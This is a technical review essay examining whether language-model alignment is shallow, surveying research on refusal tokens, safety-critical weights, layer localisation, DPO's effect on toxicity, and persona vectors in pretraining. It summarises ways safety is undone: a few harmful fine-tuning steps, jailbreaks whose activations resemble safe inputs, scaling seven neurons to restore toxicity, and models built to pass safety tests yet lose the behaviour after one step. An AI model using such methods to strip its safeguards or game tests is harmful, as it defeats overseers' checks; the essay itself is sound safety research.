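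A token contributes to the gradient only if choosing a different one would change the expected harm. Suppose refusing in the first few words leads to an expected harm of 0.01 and complying leads to 0.9. Those first words then contribute a lot to the gradient. If every possible continuation of the refusal leaves the expected harm at 0.01, the covariance is zero and the remaining tokens contribute nothing.

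The contribution is exactly zero only if the opening fully settles whether the response is harmful, which it doesn't when a response begins innocently and becomes harmful halfway through. Young also concludes that later predictions stay close to the base model's, but the analysis treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A transformer shares its weights across positions, so training on the opening can change later predictions.

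Bach and colleagues offer a broader explanation, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients in any next-token training because they influence everything that follows. The data may also contribute. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different Qi), found that the difference between preferred and rejected replies is often concentrated in the early tokens. None of these explanations identifies which layers change, since the gradients from the first and last tokens of a response both pass through the whole network.

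### Few parameters

The parameter claim can mean that training changed few weights, that changing a few would be enough, or that the behaviour depends on only a few. The sparse updates of reinforcement learning are evidence for the first, and the success of LoRA is evidence for the second. Safety researchers usually mean the third. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) found that the safety of Llama-2 chat models depended heavily on about 3% of their weights, and that fine-tuning could still undermine it when those weights were protected.

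In one sense, shallow alignment means that safety depends on a small fraction of a model's weights. Researchers test this by scoring how much each weight matters for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then looking for weights that matter only for refusals. The claim would be wrong if safety depended on most of the network, and less credible if the weights found this way changed with the set of harmful requests used.

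Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They applied published methods for finding "safety regions" to ten datasets each. They measured overlap as the number of components selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one. The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings, but never above 0.37 after they removed components that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This measure is strict, because a component missed with even one dataset is excluded. Selecting a few percent of the weights at random would give almost no overlap. The results therefore suggest that some weights matter for safety more consistently than others, but not that a model has one fixed safety region.

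In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) also found evidence against a separate safety component. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five models. Restricting later fine-tuning to these directions made it more effective than restricting it to random ones, whether the new data taught mathematics or harmful behaviour. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

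*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) examined an earlier proposal that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few "toxic" neurons. In four models, those neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Some of these shifts increased toxicity, but slightly more of them reduced it.

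### Late layers and easy reversal

One source for the late-layer claim is a 2023 study in which Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks. Yang and colleagues summarize it as finding that fine-tuning produced "wrappers", which are localized weight changes in later layers. Weight changes can show where training acted, but a better test is to restore the base model's weights in some layers of the aligned model. The claim would be false for a behaviour that survived restoring the late layers but disappeared when the earlier layers were restored. Changes can also be localized outside the late layers. *Alignment may be localized* reports that preference alignment in one model was concentrated in a few circuits in the middle layers.

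The claim about reversal is that further training easily undoes alignment. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes alignment as often fragile under later fine-tuning. The natural measure is how much further training it takes for a behaviour to fall below some threshold. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six steps of training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The claim would be false if aligned behaviour lasted about as long as the model's other skills under comparable training.

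Ordinary safety tests can't establish whether a model's safe behaviour will survive further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that passed standard tests but lost the tested behaviour after one training step on harmless data. Their experiment doesn't show that normally trained models are this fragile.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Some of the language of shallowness comes from a hypothesis originally about the style of a model's answers. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which already-learned formats to use in conversation. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, so the study assembled 1,000 prompts with responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

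Learning this style does not necessarily make a model safer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025, not the Chen group that compared activation geometry) reports that a version of Llama-2-7B trained with the LIMA approach gave unsafe answers to 84% of harmful questions, compared with 66% for the base model.

To test the hypothesis themselves, they left every transformer layer of the base model unchanged and adjusted only the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into token scores, so that the output imitated the aligned model's. This eliminated unsafe answers on their benchmark, just as full alignment did, but it recovered on average only 58% of alignment's gains in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. The adjusted matrix also imitated the first ten or so tokens much better than later ones. Changing the final matrix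 can therefore be enough to pass a refusal test, but this doesn't show that ordinary alignment training makes its changes there.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) varied the amount of fine-tuning data. Improvements in style and format levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But performance on tasks like mathematics kept improving with more data, roughly as a power law, and the models could also learn new facts, so the hypothesis does not explain post-training in general.

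*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces "superficial" with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it defines

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems. The finding that more data keeps improving performance is consistent with shallow alignment in this sense, since a higher target may need a longer program.

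Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. This may be partly because its post-training data included training problems for the same test. Program length is also separate from all four claims about shallowness, because a program could consist of a few kilobytes of examples, and training on them could still change every weight in the network.

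### Why one claim doesn't imply another

The four hypothetical cases below each satisfy one claim and fail the other three, so none of the claims implies any other.

| Hypothetical result of alignment training | First tokens only? | Few parameters? | Late layers only? | Easily reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most weights in the early layers change, but the effect is limited to the opening words. It survives long fine-tuning. | Yes | No | No | No |
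| A few weights in layer 3 change, and later layers use their output for every token of the response. The effect survives long fine-tuning. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Most weights in the last quarter of the layers change, which alters the whole response. The effect survives long fine-tuning. | No | No | Yes | No |
| Every weight in every layer changes slightly, which alters the whole response. A few steps of fine-tuning undo the effect. | No | No | No | Yes |

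The first case is possible even though every token passes through the early layers, because a layer's position in the network is separate from a token's position in the text. For example, the early layers could respond to the marker that opens the assistant's turn and add a signal to the residual stream only at that position.

Some experiments also show that these claims are distinct. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, which made its alignment reach much further into the response, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo it. Wei and colleagues' finding about protected weights shows that even when safety depends on few parameters, it can be reversed without changing them.

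The properties can still affect one another. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers reached 88.9%. When they added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, and made it much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest, the rate was 4.6%. This model's alignment therefore seems to have been easy to reverse partly because it was concentrated in the opening tokens. The penalty applied to the model's output, and training could still change any layer, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim about late layers.

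## Whether alignment training changes only late layers

According to premise 3, alignment training mostly changes the late layers. This is plausible because a pretrained model already knows enough to answer many harmful requests, so training it to refuse might only require a small addition near the output that blocks the answer. Experiments on small synthetic models support the idea that the addition is small, but experiments that train selected layers of larger models give little reason to think it has to be near the output.

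### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, put forward the strongest version of this idea. They propose that fine-tuning rarely removes a capability. Instead, it adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, to the capability's result. If $f$ is what the pretrained model computes and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

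$$g(f(x))$$

The model no longer shows the old behaviour, but $f$ is intact, and removing $g$ brings it back.

In the main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. One model had been pretrained almost entirely on counting a's, with b's making up only 0.1% of its counting examples. On such data, it could get the right answers by counting the a's ($f$) and adding 1 ($g$). This shortcut fails on any string without the extra b.

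To look for the old capability, the researchers first pruned the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. When the model had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and reduced its accuracy on the new task. The researchers then trained linear probes on the residual stream after each layer. The probes could usually still recover the number of a's, at about the same depths as before fine-tuning.

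Finally, they trained the model on the old task again. The model that had learned the shortcut recovered in about 3,000 steps. This was faster than learning the task afresh, which took 4,500 steps for a model pretrained to count b's instead. But it was slower than the 100 to 1,000 steps taken by models that had practiced counting b's more in pretraining and so needed the shortcut less.

A test with models that write children's stories is closer to alignment, because the training was meant to suppress an unwanted behaviour. Jain and colleagues trained the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then retrained them to write twists again. In one version, suppressing twists reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. Retraining raised it to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% after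 the same numbers of steps.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can hide a capability without destroying it, but much weaker evidence about which layers it changes. The researchers mention that when a model relied on a shortcut, they could often find the wrapper's components in the latter half of the network. But a wrapper has to act after the capability it modifies, since a model can't add 1 to a count before it has counted. A refusal only has to come after the model has recognized the request as harmful, which could happen well before the last layers.

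### How safety training separates requests

In a second study led by Jain, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined safety training itself. They built an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with something to perform it on. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, much as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. The model learned to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a special empty token. The researchers compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

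They measured whether a layer treats safe and unsafe inputs differently by comparing distances. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the layer's average activation for input $x$, and $\mu_\ell^S$ and $\mu_\ell^U$ are its averages over safe and unsafe inputs, then

$$\tau_\ell(x)=\|a_\ell(x)-\mu_\ell^U\|-\|a_\ell(x)-\mu_\ell^S\|$$

This measure is positive for an input closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average. Safety training separated safe inputs from unsafe ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised training did. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern.

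To explain the separation, the researchers looked at the change $\Delta W$ in the first matrix of the MLP. For an incoming activation $a$, the new matrix produces

$$W_{\mathrm{after}}\,a = W_{\mathrm{before}}\,a+\Delta W a$$

For safe inputs, $\Delta W a$ was close to zero, so the layer worked almost as before. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce. The activations of some successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) resembled those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them, which may explain why they worked. When the researchers scaled up the change, using $W_{\mathrm{before}}+\alpha\Delta W$ with $\alpha$ above 1, models given supervised safety training became more resistant to jailbreaks without performing worse on safe inputs.

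$\Delta W$ acts as a wrapper that responds mainly to unsafe requests. But Jain and colleagues studied the weights mainly in the last two layers, which they chose because the separation was strongest there. That separation could come partly from weight changes in earlier layers.

### Small changes across the network

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared weights throughout a network and found that the changes were not concentrated near the output. (A different Lee studied interactions between layers.) They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, produce less toxic text. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

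Their explanation treats the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, a fixed set of weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to $m_i$. Some value vectors made insults and swear words more likely. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, along with everything else. Every parameter vector in the new model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

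The residual stream did shift, so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues traced the shift before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, to many small changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of what they add. For example, if a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.01 along the direction of the shift, the neuron adds 0.001 to the shift, and a thousand such neurons add 1.

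The researchers easily restored the toxic capability. When they multiplied by ten the weights that determine when seven toxic neurons activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This is consistent with the wrapper hypothesis that fine-tuning bypasses capabilities without deleting them. But the bypass consisted of small changes spread over many layers, rather than a localized change near the output.

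Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term in preference training, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term, so it might allow large, localized changes in late layers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The term penalizes changes in the model's predictions, not its weights, and it doesn't favour any particular depth. Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing such a penalty barely affected how many weights changed, though they didn't test whether it affected which layers changed.

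In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), DPO shifted activations less than supervised training on refusals did, which is some indirect evidence that the penalty held the model back. But DPO also improved safety only modestly, so it may have had a weaker effect overall. Learning rates could also explain the smaller shift. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the peak rate was 80 times lower in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning.

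The GPT-2 study and the counting study also used different models, tasks and measures. A proper test would train copies of one model on the same preferred replies, with and without the KL term, match the total weight change, and compare how that change is distributed across the layers.

### The neuron-level account of DPO

A later study by Yang and colleagues, with Lee as a co-author, showed that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They tested this by patching, or copying activations from one model into another. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. When they patched the original model with the DPO model's activations for just the neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words, the score fell only to 0.491.

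To explain the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues sorted all the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. In Llama, each of the four groups contained about a quarter of these neurons, and patching all four lowered the toxicity score to 0.278, close to DPO's result. In Mistral-7B, the same patching lowered the score to 0.138, further than DPO's 0.191, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic.

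This study gives the late-layer claim some support, but only for activations. The net reduction in toxicity was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tended to grow towards the output. Yang and colleagues note that this may partly reflect their measure, because they defined the toxic direction with a probe on the last layer. The weights showed no large change anywhere, and every MLP value vector kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with its original.

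### An apparent early-layer effect of safety training

One recent result seems to contradict the late-layer claim. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (May 2026), Chopra reports that safety training disturbed an early layer more than a late one, unlike training on three other tasks. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a 26-layer model, on refusing harmful requests, judging whether one sentence follows from another, grade-school maths and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used 50 examples and the others used 2,000 each.

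Chopra then passed the activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 through sparse autoencoders made for the original model. Chopra found the main directions in which training had shifted the activations, pushed the original activations along each direction, and recorded which features switched on or off. For safety training, 30 features flipped at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, an early-to-late ratio of 3. The ratio was 1 for sentence judgments, 0.5 for maths and 0.2 for tool calling.

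However, the totals don't measure how many features training disturbed. For each direction that caused unusually many flips, Chopra listed the ten features that flipped most often, so every total is ten times the number of such directions. Comparing 30 features with 10 therefore means comparing three directions with one. The table lists these counts alongside a more direct measure, the cosine similarity between the features' values before and after training.

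| Training task | Similarity, layer 7 | Similarity, layer 13 | Similarity, layer 22 | Unusual directions, layer 7 | Unusual directions, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 | 3 | 1 |
| Sentence judgments | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 | 1 | 1 |
| Maths | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool calling | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 | 1 | 5 |

Measured by similarity, the safety run changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other runs did. It also changed layer 7 slightly less than the maths and sentence runs did.

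Even the count of three at layer 7 may come from the selection rule. Chopra kept only enough directions to explain 90% of the shift, and in the safety run a single direction explained 89.3% at that layer, so there were probably very few to choose from. A direction counted as unusual if its flip rate was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In a set of three, no direction can pass that threshold, because the maximum is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, standard deviations above the average. When no direction passed, the rule took the top five, or all of them if there were fewer than five. If only three directions were kept, layer 7 would therefore get a count of three however little safety training had disturbed it.

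Chopra also started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already instruction-tuned, so the study measured the effect of further safety training on an assistant, not the change from a pretrained model to an aligned one. It examined only three layers of one small model, which makes it weak evidence that safety training acts early. Its similarity scores too come from activations, so they don't establish that the weights changed late either.

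### Training only some of the layers

Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if alignment training updated only the late layers. Two related papers have since tested this with DPO. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025; a different Zhu from those in earlier sections) first fine-tuned base models on conversations, then ran DPO on preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In Llama-3.1-8B, they applied DPO to only the first layer, the last layer, the first three or the last three, and froze the rest. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) reports the same figures for that model and adds Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives percentage win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of chat responses. The figures for no DPO and for DPO on all layers come from Zhu and colleagues.

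| Layers trained with DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Last layer | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Last three layers | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| First layer | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| First three layers | 11.7 | 25.3 |
| All layers | 11.6 | 26.2 |

In the larger model, training the first layer alone gave about 94% of the improvement from full DPO, while training the last layer alone gave about 20%. On another chat test, which also adjusts for response length, the figures were 69% and 6%. Training only the last layer made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at general conversation than it was before DPO.

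One likely reason is that every later layer can use its existing abilities to process a change made in the first layer, while a change in the last layer can only adjust what the earlier layers have already computed.

Zhu and colleagues used a single learning rate for the comparison, and the last layers might have done better with another. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the learning rate tenfold cut full DPO's Arena-Hard score from 45.5 to 31.0. The experiment also shows that changing the first layer can be enough, but it doesn't show that ordinary DPO changes that layer most. Even so, it is strong evidence that preference training doesn't have to work through the late layers.

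For safety training, the middle of the network seems to work best. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applied small LoRA updates to 16 of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, aiming to make it safer without weakening its reasoning. Updating layers 17–32 gave the best balance. On two of the four reasoning and coding tests, it did about as well as updating every layer, and on the other two it did slightly worse. Layers 5–20 and layers 25–40 were both noticeably worse. These ranges overlap, and the experiment didn't test the last eight layers on their own.

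*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) trained a 26-layer model for safety through one layer at a time, and layers 15 and 20 gave better results than layers 5 and 10. Features that distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour were clearest in layers 15 to 23 and less clear in the last two. But the method builds its updates from those features, so it favours layers where they are clearest. The best layers in this model were past the halfway point, which supports a weak version of the late-layer claim, but the last layers were again not the most useful.

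Both results resemble those for supervised fine-tuning on general skills, where Zhao and colleagues found that training only the middle layers worked better than training all of them.

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, let an algorithm choose what to train. After supervised fine-tuning had changed the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, they gave each component a switch $\gamma_i$ that is either 0 or 1,

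$$\theta_i^{\mathrm{mask}}=\theta_i+\gamma_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

and searched for the limited set of changes that best preserved the fine-tuned model's performance. Training only the most important 10% to 30% of components came close to training all of them, and freezing the least important quarter or so improved the results. The important components were almost 90% the same across three instruction datasets, though they differed between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B. (The researchers counted the top 75% as important, so two random selections would already overlap by 60% to 75%, depending on how one measures overlap.)

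The study uses "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, such as the one that computes attention queries at a given depth. Its results therefore show that much of the change in fine-tuning is unnecessary, but not whether the necessary changes are early or late in the network. The datasets taught general instruction-following, so different matrices could be important for refusals.

### Where models decide to refuse

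Studies of finished models also point mostly to the middle layers. *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao et al., 2024) identifies a small block of neighbouring middle layers that is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu et al.) also finds many safety-critical parameters in the middle layers of ordinary models. But in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, it finds them mostly in late MLPs. The claim that alignment training changes only late layers could therefore be more accurate for mixture-of-experts models than for ordinary ones.

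A model can recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on reasoning. In layers 15 to 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, activations shifted 25% to 50% more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, but a probe could still identify harmful requests with 98% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, probes at these layers could already predict whether the model would refuse or comply, so fine-tuning seems to have damaged that decision rather than the recognition of harm. This resembles the wrapper hypothesis, in which the underlying capability stays intact, except that here fine-tuning suppressed refusal instead of harmful behaviour.

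Patching has located the changes more precisely, though in a very small experiment. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, for 80 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Activations from the middle of the network most increased the base model's preference for the preferred reply, and a regression selected only layer 8 of 16.

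This peak is hard to interpret because it may come from weight changes in earlier layers rather than in layer 8 itself. Also, copying the complete residual stream at the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. If patching late layers had little effect, the procedure may have copied only part of the stream, or the middle-layer patches may have had effects beyond reproducing the tuned model's behavior.

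### What remains of the late-layer claim

In the DPO models in these studies, alignment training changed the weights slightly throughout the network, not only in the late layers. The claim that it changes only the late layers is closer to true for supervised fine-tuning, where the weights of those layers usually change most. But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that produce the new behaviour, and training only the middle layers often works better.

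The evidence still supports the narrower claim that a change near the output can be enough for some aligned behaviour. For example, adjusting only the final matrix can make a base model refuse like an aligned one. As in the wrapper experiments, DPO can suppress an ability that remains in the network, and a small intervention can bring it back.

This shows that one half of premise 3 can be true without the other. In GPT-2, alignment was superficial in the sense that changing seven neurons undid it, even though the training had altered every layer. Developers therefore can't make alignment durable just by ensuring that training changes the early layers. It may matter more whether training removes the unwanted ability or only bypasses it.

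The most direct test would be to take checkpoints from before and after a training stage that used only alignment data, then restore the old weights in one block of layers at a time. If restoring the late layers removed the wording of refusals but left the model's choices in unfamiliar dilemmas unchanged, the claim that alignment training changes only late layers would hold for style but not for values.

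## When moral and character representations form

If pretraining has already taught a model what cruelty, flattery and honesty look like, alignment training may not have to change much. Whether that change is superficial, as in premise 3, depends partly on what the model has learned before alignment training. Checkpoints from pretraining suggest that it has learned a lot, since directions for character traits and simple moral distinctions both appear very early. But which of these directions shape an assistant's behaviour also depends on later training.

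### Persona vectors during pretraining

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* introduced the term "persona vector" for a direction in a model's activation space that tracks and controls a character trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for these directions in checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, studying four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

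Pretrained models don't reliably follow an instruction to act evil, so the researchers had the model continue text about a character called Alex. One description made Alex malicious and another made him kind. After each came an unfinished sentence, for example about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and matched the description. They averaged the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over the generated tokens, then subtracted one average from the other:

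$$v_\ell=\bar h_\ell^{+}-\bar h_\ell^{-}$$

Here $+$ marks the continuations that show the trait and $-$ those that show its opposite. To steer a model, they added the vector to the residual stream as the model wrote:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}$$

The number $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so $c=0.5$ adds a vector half that length. Without this scaling, the same $c$ would steer more strongly at some checkpoints than at others, because activation size varies a lot during pretraining. The researchers then measured how much steering raised the trait score on 20 new prompts.

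They sampled 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. The first usable vectors came at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherently. When asked at 21 billion tokens how Alex would deal with business competitors, the steered model wrote that he would have to kill them, while the unsteered model wrote that he would make things nobody else could.

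Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made from the same continuations with shuffled labels. The real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger, so the effect depends on a vector's direction and not just its length. The evil trait reached full strength almost as soon as the researchers could measure it, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

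The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. This is a real resemblance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, although activations don't spread evenly over all those dimensions, which makes chance resemblance somewhat more likely. Still, only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Most of the change came early in pretraining.

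A trait doesn't have one exact direction, even in a finished model. Vectors for evil taken from descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, though each could usually steer the model on the other kinds of text. The steering effects were moderate on average. In the final pretrained model, the vector from descriptions raised the evil score by about 13 points, from below 2.

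Vectors from early pretraining also steered the post-trained versions of Olmo 3, and those from later checkpoints worked better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions instead of building new ones. Their results for another model, Apertus 8B, mostly agree. The exception was evil, the most safety-relevant of the four traits, where vectors from before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

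In Olmo 3, SFT made only impoliteness harder to induce by steering. Steering towards evil and sycophancy lost much of its effect at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly further. The researchers describe this as suppression of the traits, but they measured how well the model resists steering, not how often it shows the traits without it.

For each trait, the study steered at one fixed layer, either 16 or 20 out of 32, because earlier work had found that middle-to-late layers are best for steering. It therefore shows when each trait's direction formed at that layer, but not whether it formed sooner at other layers.

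### Moral distinctions and tolerance to noise

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares layers using linear probes on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The study covers 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens. The probes had to tell apart the two nearly identical sentences in each pair. The simplest moral pairs differ by one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the compositional pairs, the moral difference depends on how the words combine. For example, someone lies to their parents either to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him.

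| Distinction | Step at which average accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral, compositional | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical or not | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The probes that reached 70% sooner were those for which the word-only classifier was more accurate, so the order may partly reflect how easily single words give away the answer. The figure of 5,000 is an average over four ways of splitting the data, which gave between 4,000 and 7,000. In a second test that controls better for word cues, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of compositional pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of their key words. Accuracy rose from 55% before training to 67% at step 2,000,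 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000. A word-only classifier got about 60%. So the model learned to represent some moral distinctions that depend on context, and it learned them early. They were easiest to read in the middle layers, 8 to 10 of 16.

Once a probe is nearly always right, its accuracy can't reveal further change. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to make the probe fail. If $A_\ell(\sigma)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the critical noise is

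$$\sigma_\ell^*=\min\{\sigma\in\{0.1,\,0.3,\,1,\,3,\,10\}: A_\ell(\sigma)<0.6\}$$

If even the strongest noise doesn't push accuracy below 60%, the layer scores 10. A high score means that the two kinds of sentence lie far apart in the activations, or that many directions carry the distinction, so noise in some of them does little harm. These are the averages for the single-word moral pairs:

| Step | Probe accuracy, all layers | Critical noise, early layers | Critical noise, middle layers | Critical noise, late layers |
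|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed after step 4,000, but tolerance to noise in the early layers fell from 10.0 to 1.8. This complicates the claim that early layers settle first, since one property of their activations was still changing long after accuracy levelled off. The late layers may also have been changing. Their score was already at the maximum, so the test would have missed any rise, or any fall that left them able to withstand the strongest noise.

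A bigger weakness of the comparison between layers is that Reblitz-Richardson did not adjust the noise to the size of the activations. If two layers arranged the sentences identically but one had activations five times larger, that layer would tolerate five times as much noise. The residual stream often grows as layers add to it, which could make late layers look more robust than they are. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the problem and leaves the adjusted test for future work.

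The study is also small. The author ran all the experiments on one laptop in about six hours of computing. Five checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed a similar difference between early and late layers, but the author did not test the compositional pairs at that size.

Reblitz-Richardson also fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 on three kinds of text. Probe accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 74% to 75%, but average critical noise was 7.4 after fables and fairy tales, 6.9 after text by Darwin and 5.6 after repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong". Training on repeated moral rules may therefore produce a more fragile representation than training on stories, though this is one small comparison.

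None of these tests shows that the model prefers moral actions, since a model needs to recognize betrayal both to write a convincing villain and to avoid betraying anyone. The layers where moral information is most readable may also differ from those where it has the most causal effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they were about 10 layers apart.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of how these early representations become an assistant's character. During pretraining, a model must learn to simulate many kinds of people in order to predict text written by and about them. Post-training then selects one kind of character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, much of an AI assistant's behavior follows from that character's traits.

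A strict version treats fine-tuning as an update of probabilities. If $k$ is a possible character for the Assistant, a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$ changes the probability of $k$ roughly as Bayes' rule would:

$$P(k\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,k)\,P(k\mid x)$$

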